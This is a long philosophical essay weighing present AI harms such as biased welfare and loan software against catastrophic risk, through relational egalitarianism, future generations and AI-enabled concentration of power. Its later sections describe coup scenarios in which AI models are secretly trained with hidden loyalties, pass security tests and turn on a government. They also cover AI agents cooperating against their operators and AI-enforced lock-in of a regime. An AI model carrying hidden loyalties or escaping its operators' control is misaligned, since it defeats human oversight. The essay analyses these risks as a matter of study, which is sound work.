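Birhane's theory differs from Anderson's. Birhane would distrust a single scale of harm because it leaves out history and context, while Anderson's reason is that status is not a quantity of goods. Birhane also cares about well-being, since she wants ethics to improve the "material conditions" of the people most affected. Her questions about who benefits and who is harmed apply equally to a system that might kill everyone. She says she is offering a critique rather than a list of solutions, and she gives no rule for dividing a budget.

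### Two refused loans

Suppose Joan and Leila each apply for a loan to start a business, and both could repay it. Joan's bank turns her down because a random fault has corrupted her file. Leila's bank turns her down because its software flags members of her ethnic group as suspect. Their losses are the same, but Leila seems to have an additional complaint.

In real life, Leila would usually lose more well-being than Joan. She may feel humiliated, other banks may refuse her for the same reason, and people like her may stop applying. A careful count would include these effects, so to test the claim properly, we need a case where the two losses are equal overall. Suppose that Joan wanted a larger loan, and that losing it is exactly as bad for her as everything that happens to Leila, including the humiliation and the later refusals.

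Someone who compares only well-being must now be indifferent about which refusal to prevent. Yet many people would see a difference. Both Joan and Leila can demand an apology and a fresh decision, but Leila can also demand that the bank stop treating people like her as suspects. This is some evidence that the wrong done to Leila is more than lost well-being. It isn't proof, because discrimination ordinarily does more harm than random mistakes, and our judgements may reflect that even when we assume the two refusals do equal harm.

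In other cases, the person feels no loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes care-home staff who talk to an elderly resident as if she were a child. They would be treating her disrespectfully even if she did not notice and suffered no ill effects. Amina's officials might be able to stop her payments on a whim but never do so. She would lose no money, but she would still depend on their goodwill.

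Kong finds similar wrongs in AI systems that do not withhold anything from anyone. When Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for a story about a murder involving a Pakistani and a Canadian, the models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. Kong also cites a test in which models refused, on safety grounds, to finish a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed one about John by sending him to Hawaii. Philosophers who think of equality as fair shares could treat respect as one more good to distribute. Kong answers that people cannot divide a relationship into shares. Two people who dominated each other would have equal shares of domination but would not relate as equals.

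A welfarist can give a better reply by defining well-being more broadly. If having the respect of others is itself part of a good life, Leila loses something that Joan keeps, even if Leila never finds out. Kolodny would say this gets the explanation backwards, since Leila's treatment is bad for her only because it is an affront to her as an equal. He may be right, but a ranking could still include her loss. The relational objection is therefore strongest against narrow measures, such as deaths, income or felt happiness. Much of the case for putting catastrophe first relies on a similarly narrow measure, the estimated cost per life saved.

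The loan case is harder to judge if the software is accurate. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank's algorithm that approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears once researchers account for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority are less likely to repay because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. People would disagree about whether the algorithm is biased.

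If Leila's bank used this algorithm, its decisions would help to keep her group poor, though they would not mark the group as suspect. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) suggests two remedies for such cases, neither of which involves auditing the software. Governments can reduce the inequalities that exist before anyone applies for a loan, or they can make a refusal less damaging. A public fund for small businesses would do the second.

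### Unlike goods and a fixed budget

The ministry has only £10 million. If it spends £6 million on protecting claimants from domination and £4 million on preventing catastrophe, it has made a choice between them, even if its officials refuse to compare the two on a common scale.

Relational egalitarians can accept this and still deny that every choice compares two amounts of the same thing. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may think neither is better. If the music job offers £100 more a year, she may still not know which to choose, though the £100 would decide it if the careers were exactly equal. She can choose for good reasons without measuring both careers in a common unit. Officials could do the same, provided they can defend their decision to the people it affects. Some relational claims also cost little to meet. For example, the welfare office could show Amina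 her score and give her reasons without using much of the £10 million.

This answer justifies choosing without a scale, but it does not support putting present harms first. If freedom from domination and protection from catastrophe cannot be compared, neither ranks above the other, so critics who claim that domination is worse have to compare the two.

They also have to compare relational wrongs with one another. Kong reports that image software mistook South Asian wedding clothes for chain mail. This treats Western weddings as normal and others as strange, but a police system that repeatedly flags Black women as suspects is surely a more serious wrong. Anyone who agrees thinks subordination comes in degrees, which makes it easier to weigh against other things.

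### Putting a weight on subordination

An official could give subordination its own weight without treating it as lost well-being. Suppose, as before, that £10 million of audits would prevent 20,000 wrongful stoppages and that this is worth 200 lives. Suppose the same money could also pay for disclosing the secret scores and for independent appeals, which would benefit all one million claimants in the hypothetical country. Assume each death takes away 40 good years. Ending the secrecy is then worth another 68 lives if living under a secret score matters as much as losing one day of good life, and about 480 if it matters as much as losing a week.

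With the higher weight, the programme is worth about 680 lives instead of 200. To match it, research on control would have to cut the chance of a disaster that killed all ten million residents by 0.0068 percentage points, up from 0.002. Adding the relational wrong raises the programme's value this much mainly because the wrong affects everyone the office scores, not just the people whose payments stop. But a large enough reduction in risk still outweighs that wrong.

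Relational egalitarians may object to any such exchange rate. Anderson writes that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression," so the state cannot pay Amina to accept a lower status. Her claim seems right, but it concerns how to remedy a wrong to one person. The ministry is deciding which of two groups to help, and saving some people's lives need not be a way of compensating others for their low status.

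A stricter view treats equal status as a side constraint, like the rights Nozick described. The ministry would then have to repair or switch off its own scoring system before pursuing other goals. But this duty, like its debts to claimants, would not determine how it should divide the rest of its money.

Few relational egalitarians think their ideal overrides everything else. Threet argues in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities* that differences in status and power can arise from many harmless personal choices, and that a state might have to take away too much freedom to remove them completely. If personal freedom can limit the pursuit of equal relations, the protection of life presumably can too. Kong refuses to reduce fair distribution to equal relations or vice versa, and anyone who accepts both ideals will sometimes have to choose between them.

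### Extinction and the society of equals

People who prioritize preventing catastrophe may conclude that relational egalitarians should do the same, because extinction would end all equal relationships as well as unequal ones.

Relational egalitarians can agree that survival matters. Anderson's guarantees include food, shelter and medical care because nobody can live as an equal citizen without them. But something can be necessary for a goal without always deserving priority over it. Someone who already has plenty of food, for example, has no reason to keep buying more instead of seeing friends. Whether preventing extinction should take priority depends on the size of the risk. The case for putting survival first is weak if the risk is one in a million and strong if it is 5%. Survival would also not be enough for equality, because a regime that used AI to rule permanently over everyone else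 would keep people alive without letting them live as equals.

Extinction is a problem for relational egalitarianism. Relational egalitarians disagree about what a society of equals requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it might require that all members relate as equals, that all those who do relate are equals, that everyone is disposed to treat others as equals, or that nobody has the power to subordinate anyone. If these conditions are taken literally, an empty world meets all four, because it contains no one who could violate them. The difficulty resembles the levelling-down objection to outcome egalitarianism, but it concerns people's ranks instead of their shares.

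Anderson's positive aim only partly explains why extinction would be bad. She wants to create a community of equals as well as to end oppression, and an empty world contains no community. Some relational egalitarians also think such a community has value beyond what it does for each member, so its loss could be bad even if nobody were left to complain. But on this account, extinction would be bad only because it destroyed equal relationships or the hope of them. If everyone were hopelessly subordinate, there would be no such relationships or hope to destroy, yet killing everyone would still be monstrous.

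Relational egalitarians therefore need a further principle, such as that death harms people or that their lives matter for their own sake. They can add one without embarrassment, since Kolodny already recognises an interest in better lives alongside the claim against inferiority. But they then have to weigh eight billion deaths against the wrongs they started with.

Equal relations may not be enough for justice even while people are alive. Bengtson (2024), in *Unjust equal relations*, argues that equal relations can be unjust on some versions of the theory but not on others. Suppose the members of a perfectly equal society vote to accept a 5% risk of extinction to get cheaper electricity. On the versions where equal relations cannot be unjust, nobody has acted unjustly, although the decision is reckless.

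Nobody has held such a vote about AI. When a few companies expose everyone else to the risk, relational egalitarians can object without appealing to any further principle, because the companies are exercising the unchecked power that Maheshwari and Nyholm criticise.

If an AI system took power and left people alive, whether they could object to being its inferiors would depend on how a superior is defined. Kolodny describes a claim against being inferior to another "natural individual", which an AI system presumably is not. The survivors might have that claim against the people who built the system, but not against the system itself. On Anderson's definition, the system would dominate them if it had a will of its own, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have one.

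## Future people and their lack of a voice

People alive today can protest a company's reckless AI system, sue, or vote for a government that will regulate it, but people who will be born in 2150 cannot. Some longtermists conclude that anyone who cares about the powerless should care about future people most of all.

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill points out that future people cannot vote, lobby or run for office, so politicians have little reason to think about them. They cannot trade with anyone alive today, write to newspapers or march in the streets. He calls them "utterly disenfranchised". A review of his book in The Conversation adds that the living nonetheless make laws that will govern future people and take out loans that future people will have to repay.

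The reply has three premises:

1. Decisions about AI today will greatly affect future people.
2. Future people have no say in those decisions.
3. It is unjust to neglect people who have no say in a decision that greatly affects them.

Therefore, justice requires the living to take future people's interests seriously.

This conclusion does not show that future people should come first, just as lacking a lawyer entitles a defendant to a lawyer but not to an acquittal. Longtermists usually argue for that priority from the number of future people, using estimates such as the 100 trillion lives mentioned earlier. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that surviving the next century secures a vast future only if the risk of extinction then becomes very small. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to last about ten more centuries.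 With ten billion lives in each, there would be 100 billion future lives, a thousandth of the earlier estimate.

### Who belongs to a democracy

Schmidt and Barrett discuss two principles for deciding who should have a say in a democracy. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom it binds or coerces. Future people seem to qualify under both. But if there will be 100 trillion of them and each gets an equal vote, their representatives would outvote the living by more than 10,000 to one on every question. Few supporters of democracy would accept that, so future people can claim at most something weaker than equal votes.

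The political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments rule future people, because future people can repeal the laws they inherit. This argument works for tax rates but fails for lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes practically impossible to reverse. People born under a locked-in regime could not repeal the laws they inherit.

Extinction raises a different difficulty. If everyone dies in 2060, there will be nobody in 2150 who was denied a vote. A couple who decide not to have children do not wrong the child they might have had, but a couple who are going to have a child ought to think about how she will live. Similarly, a representative of the people of 2150 can ask the living to leave them a decent world if they exist. But the representative cannot appeal to justice in asking the living to make sure that they exist, because, as Barrett argued, people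 who never exist cannot be victims of injustice.

Longtermists could answer that some duties of justice are not owed to anyone in particular. Schmidt and Barrett think that if you could remove injustice from a distant country by pressing a button, you should press it even if you owe its people nothing. Because so many people are still to come, a duty to promote justice might then be mainly about the future. But if the aim is to minimize injustice, extinction would achieve it. Maximizing justice instead would imply that a large country is more just than a small one merely because it has more people. Neither result is believable, so longtermists who fear extinction would do better to appeal to the good lives it would prevent or the eight billion people it would kill.

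### The non-identity problem

Suppose a government can use up its natural resources quickly or conserve them. Using them up makes people richer now, but people alive in 2226 would have a lifetime well-being of 40, compared with 70 under conservation. The choice also affects which jobs people take, where they live, and when and with whom they have children. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Even small policies can change who is born. The European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*.

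The government uses up the resources, and Dara is born in 2226 with a well-being of 40, enough to make her life worth living. She cannot complain that the policy made her worse off, because she would not have existed without it. Under the other policy, Mei would have lived instead, with a well-being of 70, but she was never born and has no complaint either. The policy seems wrong even though it made nobody worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Hiroko's choice about when to conceive has the same structure.

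One response defines harm differently. On the threshold view, an action harms someone if it brings her into existence below a level of well-being that everyone is owed. If that level is 50, the policy harms Dara even though she is glad to be alive. But if using up the resources had left her with 60, she would have no complaint, even though a different policy would have led to a population with 70. The view therefore gives future people a claim to decent lives, but not to the best lives available.

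Derek Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether a choice affects who will exist. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent equally many children from having the same disability. One treats unborn children during pregnancy, while the other asks women to delay conception, so that different children are born. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, and many people agree. But the second programme does not make any particular child better off, so if it matters as much as the first, the reason cannot simply be that we owe it to the children.

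Mogensen found no satisfactory explanation of why Hiroko must wait. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer argues that we can have a duty to create people whose lives contain less suffering instead of different people whose lives contain more, if both groups would have lives worth living. Such a duty would apply to a government choosing between a free future and a cruel one.

The problem matters less for disasters that may come soon. Like future people, a child born in 2025 cannot vote today, but she will be 25 in 2050, and a catastrophe that year would make her worse off in the ordinary sense.

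### Why lock-in needs fewer assumptions

Greaves and MacAskill look for "persistent states", conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is one, and permanent rule by an AI system or a dictator is another. If people today can change which state the world enters, the effects of their actions will not fade over time.

How bad extinction is depends on controversial views about population ethics, which deals with how many people should exist and how well they should live. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is at worst neutral. Greaves and MacAskill argue that lock-in avoids this difficulty because a large population will exist either way, and the choice affects only how well those people live. The argument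 works even for someone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, since that person can still want there to be less misery.

The non-identity problem remains, since different people would be born under a dictatorship than in a free society. Suppose three people would each have a well-being of 20 under the dictatorship, and three different people would each have 100 in the free society. On "narrow" person-affecting views, the two outcomes can't be compared because they contain different people. On "wide" views, each person in one outcome is paired with a person in the other, and the dictatorship is worse by 80 for each pair. Greaves and MacAskill reject the narrow views because they imply that neither future is better, which seems absurd.

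Arguments about lock-in need fewer moral assumptions than arguments about extinction, but more factual ones. Extinction would be permanent, whereas a regime that seemed unshakeable might collapse after fifty years. A regime would have to last about a million years to affect 100 trillion people, but the argument from disenfranchisement doesn't depend on its lasting nearly that long. A regime that lasted 200 years would rule some 20 billion people, all of whom would have someone to blame for their lack of freedom. Longtermists who appeal to justice therefore have a better case about lock-in than about extinction.

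### Floris on "expected persons"

Dara will have rights in 2226, but it is less clear that anyone owes her anything now. On one theory, having a right means being able to demand or waive what others owe you, which a person who does not yet exist cannot do. On a rival theory, rights protect people's interests, so a policy today can violate Dara's future rights by damaging interests she will have.

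Floris (2026) argues in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* that future people already have rights. He imagines a government that could limit climate change but spends the money on trivial benefits for the living. A century later, another generation solves the problem, so the people who live two thousand years from now come to no harm. Floris believes the first government still wronged them, because it ignored their claims when making its decision. If their rights began only at birth, he argues, there would have been no right for the government to violate when it decided.

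Floris therefore gives distant future people moral status now as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. On his view, the living have "directed" duties to them, so breaking such a duty wrongs those people as well as being wrong. He compares this with respecting the wishes of the dead, who also do not exist. To answer the non-identity problem, he borrows Rahul Kumar's idea that a duty can be owed to whoever turns out to fit a description. For example, a hotel owes tomorrow's guest a clean room without knowing who the guest will be.

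Floris argues that future people will have the same status as actual persons once they are alive, but have a lower status until then. His reason is that being an expected person matters only because being an actual person matters, just as a chance to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is. He thinks preventing severe harm to future people can still come before trivial benefits to the living. But if a government could either relieve lasting hunger now or prevent an equally serious harm in two thousand years, he thinks it should relieve the hunger. He concludes that improving the long-term future can be a key moral priority but not the most important one.

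This gives critics of AI safety a reason to favour existing people when harms are otherwise equal, but the inference about status is open to doubt. Suppose a hiker has dropped two pieces of glass and has time to pick up only one. If left, one will cut a five-year-old tomorrow and the other will cut a five-year-old in ten years. Floris's view implies that, other things being equal, the hiker should prevent tomorrow's injury because the other child does not exist yet, but many people would see no reason to favour either child.

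Unequal status would also not defeat strong longtermism without a limit on adding claims together. If each future person counted half as much as a living one, 100 trillion of them would still outweigh eight billion living people by more than 6,000 to one. Curran's argument against aggregation might provide that limit. The rights Floris describes, such as those to a sustainable environment and enough resources, concern how people live once they exist. None is a right to be born, so they give no reason to prevent extinction.

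### Hupfer's charge of systematic neglect

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer objects to the cumulative effect of officials following longtermist reasoning. Hupfer cites Greaves and MacAskill's estimates that $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on malaria nets, 300,000 if spent on asteroid detection, and a trillion if spent on helping to prevent an AI takeover. On these estimates, someone who wants each dollar to do the most good would choose the far future every time. Hupfer argues that this could lead to systematic neglect of the people most in need today, particularly in low-income countries.

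Longtermists usually reply that their projects do no serious harm in the near term. Hupfer answers with an analogy to a hypothetical law that does not mention a minority, Group X, but over the years directs resources that Group X would have received to a neighbouring group, which may already be better off. After a decade, Group X is much worse off. Hupfer thinks one could reasonably say that the law has seriously harmed Group X, even though it was not intended to discriminate and took away nothing the group already had.

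Hupfer then presents longtermists with a dilemma. If they accept an absolute prohibition on causing serious harm, they must give up putting the future first. If they allow exceptions when enough is at stake, the prohibition will never protect anyone, because trillions of lives are always at stake. Hupfer also considers several other principles that would sometimes put present people first, and concludes that longtermists cannot adopt any of them without giving up basic tenets of their view.

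Her analogy supports the claim that a series of impartial decisions can harm a group. The ministry could compare audits with control research every year, find each time that the research does slightly more good, and spend £100 million over ten years without funding a single audit. Claimants would be in a position much like Sandy's, though no single decision would be to blame. Whether they had suffered an injustice would depend on what the money was spent on instead. Redirecting resources to a richer neighbour is hard to defend if it only makes the neighbour richer, but may not be if it saves the neighbour's life.

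Longtermists can also deny that the interests of future people would always outweigh those of present people. Hupfer's figures come from Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. On their restricted estimate, which counts only people on Earth, malaria nets do more good than asteroid detection, but not more than AI safety work.

According to Schmidt and Barrett, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that most work to reduce extinction risk passes rich countries' cost-benefit tests even if only living people count. This is a good reply to taxpayers in those countries but a weaker one to Hupfer, because a project can pass a test that values an American life at $10 million and still save far fewer people than malaria nets would for the same money.

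The dilemma is most serious for people who think the far future is always the most important consideration. Someone who sees it as one key priority among several can reserve part of the budget for the living, whatever the stakes. The ministry might guarantee £3 million a year for audits and let the two causes compete for the rest. Any share would be somewhat arbitrary, as most budgets are, but claimants would know they could not lose every year.

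### Who may speak for the unborn

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines let children sue the government on behalf of people not yet born. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog post that shares its title with MacAskill's book, reports that the ruling has influenced environmental law in other countries and that Wales and Hungary have created commissioners to represent future people.

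There is little evidence about how much these institutions have achieved. The children wanted the government to cancel logging licences, but the ruling cancelled none and only allowed their case to proceed. The Welsh commissioner can advise public bodies but cannot overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped plans for a motorway that the commissioner had criticised, but cost was among its reasons, so it might have dropped them without the advice. Hungary made its commissioner a deputy to a general ombudsman in 2012. Politicians can weaken such an office whenever it becomes inconvenient, and as Third Bit observes, they have no electoral reason to make sacrifices for people who cannot vote.

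Ordinary democracy may do more for future people than special offices. Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Democracies also tend to be rich, however, so democracy may not be the cause. Schmidt and Barrett also cite a survey in which most lawyers and members of the public thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. If the survey is right, living people could vote for that protection themselves.

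Future people cannot contradict or dismiss those who represent them, which gives their representatives unusual freedom. A safety researcher could claim that the people of 2150 would want AI control research, and an oil company could claim that they would want economic growth. Such judgements can go wrong. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and probably would not have thought of promoting science. Representatives can be more confident about what almost anyone would need, such as food, safety and the freedom to change inherited institutions.

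*What We Owe the Past*, an essay critical of MacAskill, notes that he presents longtermism as an extension of civil rights struggles and quotes his admission that we cannot give future people genuine political power. Most people who lack a voice in politics today can still speak for themselves. An essay on the website Afflictor points out that foreigners have no vote on decisions that affect them, but they can ask their own governments to object or write articles for our newspapers. A data worker in Nairobi can describe her working conditions to American legislators, if they will listen, and correct anyone who misrepresents her.

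Future people therefore have even less of a voice than the living poor, but this does not necessarily give them a stronger claim to attention. The ministry cannot put people from 2150 on the panel that divides its £10 million, but it could add welfare claimants at almost no cost, and they would know things about the software that the officials do not.

Whether people without a voice are neglected also depends on whether people with one share their interests. Voters who never claim benefits may care little about biased welfare software. But they do not want AI to kill them, so they have their own reasons to support work that would also protect future generations. Future people are more likely to be neglected when a harm, such as a dictatorship in the next century, would arrive long after today's voters are dead.

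### Richer or poorer than today's poor

If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, the average person will be more than four times as rich in a century. Schmidt and Barrett note that giving overriding weight to the worst off might count against longtermism if future people are better off than we are. But they think any plausible concern for equality must let very large gains to others outweigh the interests of the worst off.

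Growth may also fail to reach some people, and the average is the wrong figure for judging work on lock-in. Suppose a poor claimant today has a lifetime well-being of 25, and a typical person in the next century will have 100 if society stays free but only 10 under a permanent dictatorship. On the prioritarian formula with a γ of 1, a small benefit to the claimant counts four times as much as the same benefit to someone in the free society. But work to prevent the dictatorship makes a difference only if one would otherwise have arisen. The people it spares would have had a well-being of 10, so a small benefit to one of them counts two and a half times as much as the same benefit to the claimant.

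The result also depends on when officials apply the extra weight. If the chance of dictatorship is 5%, a typical future person seems to have an expected well-being of 95.5. An *ex ante* prioritarian would then treat future people as well off, while an *ex post* prioritarian would give extra weight to anyone who ends up living under the dictatorship. The 95.5 figure is misleading because of the non-identity problem. Different people would be born under the dictatorship and in the free society, so no individual has a 95% chance of the good life and a 5% chance of the bad one.

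## AI-enabled concentration of power

No dictatorship has been permanent, partly because every dictator has needed other people to guard the palace, collect taxes and arrest opponents. Any of these people may refuse. If AI systems could do this work instead, a small group might seize power with very little help and keep it.

Both sides of the dispute have reason to fear AI-enabled concentration of power. The DAIR statement criticized concentrated power, and many longtermists count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

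### Why rulers need other people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators got into the building anyway and voted within three hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

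A plan that needs many people is fragile. Suppose a coup requires 1,000 officers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing openly or warning the press. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did the work of all but ten, the chance would be about 90%. Real officers watch one another and often all obey or all refuse, but ten conspirators are still much easier to keep together than 1,000.

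Rulers also need people in peacetime. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while asking little of anyone else. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was already one before the discovery.

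AI could weaken this dependence in four steps:

1. Rulers or owners replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems.
2. The people they replace can no longer stop anything by striking, deserting or disobeying.
3. Those who control the AI systems need to make fewer concessions, so they make fewer.
4. They use their position to block the remaining ways of removing them.

Each step could fail. AI systems cannot yet replace an army, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might still care about them or have to win elections. But a vote removes a government only if someone enforces the result, and in this scenario the enforcers would be machines the government controls.

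### How a regime could become permanent

Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, the inner circle splits, the population revolts or a foreign army wins. AI could make each of these less likely. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that AI surveillance and longer lives might let dictators stay in power for a very long time.

A dictator who wants a regime to last must trust a successor to maintain it, and even an immortal dictator might have a change of heart. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a ruler could avoid both problems by putting an AI system in charge of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, the system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign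 army could remove it.

The paper also suggests that settling space could make divisions of power permanent. Star systems are so far apart that a defender might hold one against a much richer attacker, so whoever arrived first could keep it. This possibility is far more remote than a dictatorship on Earth, and people can worry about the constitution without accepting it.

A regime that is insecure at first could still become permanent. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a dictator who can count on only ten years in power uses them to secure another twenty, and within those twenty gets AI that can entrench the regime for good. An ordinary decline of democracy in the 2020s could therefore have unusually lasting effects. The paper describes lock-in of some kind as at least as likely this century as extinction, but it gives no calculation, and no one has ever tried to make software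 enforce the same rules for thousands of years.

### Coups by very small groups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI is more capable than people at most tasks, a handful of people, or even one, could stage a coup in an established democracy.

In one of their scenarios, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. In another, the head of an AI company secretly trains its models to serve him. The models pass the army's security tests, the army installs them in its robots, and the robots later turn on the government. Such models could also give the same hidden loyalty to new models they help build. In the third, which doesn't require disloyal AI at the start, a few people inside a company or government have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion,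 hacking and weapons design, and they use it to gain more power until nobody can stop them.

Rival groups would have AI too, which makes it harder for any one group to use it to seize power. If five companies had equally good models, a plotter at one of them would face defenders with the same tools. The danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of the others, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to share their strongest systems with several independent parties.

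Developers could also train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers gave South Korea. But anyone who can retrain a system can make it obey such orders, so the protection depends on how well the rules limit who may retrain it.

An attempted coup might also fail because the AI systems it relies on don't follow instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated against their operators' intentions, and a would-be dictator who gave such systems an army could lose control of it to them. He would already have dismissed the people who might have taken it back, so the attempt could also make an AI takeover more likely.

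This complicates the case for the ministry's research on control. An AI system that reliably does what its operators want is safer if the operators are accountable, but a usurper needs the same reliability. The research would reduce both dangers only if it also addressed whom the system should obey.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power even if nobody plots to take it. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumer spending about 70%, so most businesses need people as workers and customers. If AI did most of the work, income would go to whoever owned the AI. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept humans in its army might fear falling behind its rivals. Each decision to replace someone could be sensible, but together these decisions would leave most people with little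 influence over the economy or the state.

Officials could lose influence in the same way while keeping their titles. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares this to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but ministers controlled the information that reached them. A modern official might sign 200 decisions a day that an AI system had drafted, choosing among options the system had selected. She could reject any decision, but she would rarely know enough to do so.

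Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would move the problem to the state, which would no longer need its citizens' taxes and could threaten to stop their payments. But people who depend on the state can still have political power. Pensioners in democracies already live largely on state payments, and politicians court them because they vote. However, those votes count because human officials, police and soldiers uphold them, and it is unclear whether they would still count if AI did those jobs.

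Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, relates such slow changes to existential catastrophe by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A *decisive* risk is the danger of an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have destroyed trust in institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into wars that nobody can stop.

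AI ethics researchers already study many of the harms in this scenario, so if Kasirzadeh is right, they are also studying part of the path to catastrophe. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so the example is better evidence that shocks spread than that they can be permanent. The same erosion of institutions might also lead to a regime so stable that nobody can change it, rather than to collapse.

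Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, leaves out resistance. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people who expect to lose their jobs or their votes may organise, strike or demand bans well before AI can do what they fear. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

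The objection is strongest for the early stages, when companies and governments still need the people who would resist. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that a general strike would achieve much less once machines could do the strikers' work. If the objection and this argument are both right, people who want to keep their influence should use it early.

### Why the harm is both unjust and catastrophic

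A cruel AI-backed dictatorship would be unjust by ordinary standards, because its subjects would live under domination and have no part in making the laws they obeyed. Some of them would be people alive today, to whom the non-identity problem does not apply.

Such a dictatorship would also be catastrophic because of its scale and permanence. A government that oppresses ten million people for twenty years causes 200 million person-years of oppression. A world regime over eight billion people would pass that total in about nine days, and it might last for centuries.

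AI-enabled concentration of power does not threaten everyone equally, although critics of AI safety say that catastrophe does. The owners of the AI systems would gain from it. The poor would probably lose their bargaining power first, because many of them have nothing to withhold except their labour. A data worker in Nairobi who lost her job would have much less to bargain with than a landowner who lost his, because he would still have land that others wanted. Critics who care about the worse off therefore have their own reason to prevent this catastrophe.

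### A prosperous society with permanent owners

The two sides may disagree about a gentler version. Suppose that in 2100, twelve families own the AI systems that produce nearly everything and also run the police. They are generous, and the typical person has a lifetime well-being of 120, compared with 100 in a free society that uses AI less efficiently. People can say and do almost anything, but they cannot remove the families or change the laws.

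Kulveit and colleagues would call this *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose control, rather than *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They think it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. A welfarist who measures well-being by health, comfort and happiness would have to call it an improvement. A relational egalitarian would call it unjust, because everyone else depends on the families' goodwill, just as Amina depended on officials who never stopped her payments.

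The welfarist still has reason to worry about the families' descendants. Suppose people's well-being would be only 10 under cruel owners. Average well-being would then be lower than in the free society if more than about 18% of generations had cruel owners. An *ex post* prioritarian with a γ of 1, who gives extra weight to those who suffer under cruel owners, would reject the families' rule if more than about 7% of generations had them. Hereditary rulers have seldom been reliable enough to meet either standard, so in practice all three would probably oppose the families.

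But if the families used AI to lock in a constitution that forced every later generation of owners to be generous, the welfarist's worry would disappear. Permanence would then count in the regime's favour, whereas it made a cruel regime much worse. A relational egalitarian might welcome the limit on the families' whims but would still object that the other residents had no say in the constitution and could never amend it. A welfarist could agree if self-government were itself part of a good life and losing it took away more than 20 points. Otherwise, the two would disagree even if they made the same predictions about AI.

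### What had happened by 2026

Computing power for AI is highly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15%. Companies' share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%, and most of the rest was publicly owned. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) adds that rising costs keep universities and small organisations out of research on the most advanced models, and that governments increasingly depend on private infrastructure for military purposes.

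The market for the models is concentrated too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through online interfaces. Three competitors are much less dangerous than one, and a business that dislikes its supplier can switch. Still, a plot to build secret loyalties into most of the models businesses use would need accomplices in only three companies.

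Developers also decide who may use their models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operated, and gave national security as a reason. The decision may have been right, but no legislature made it. Limits on models' dangerous skills, such as finding unknown security flaws, raise a similar problem because they can keep those skills from criminals while leaving them available to the company's own staff.

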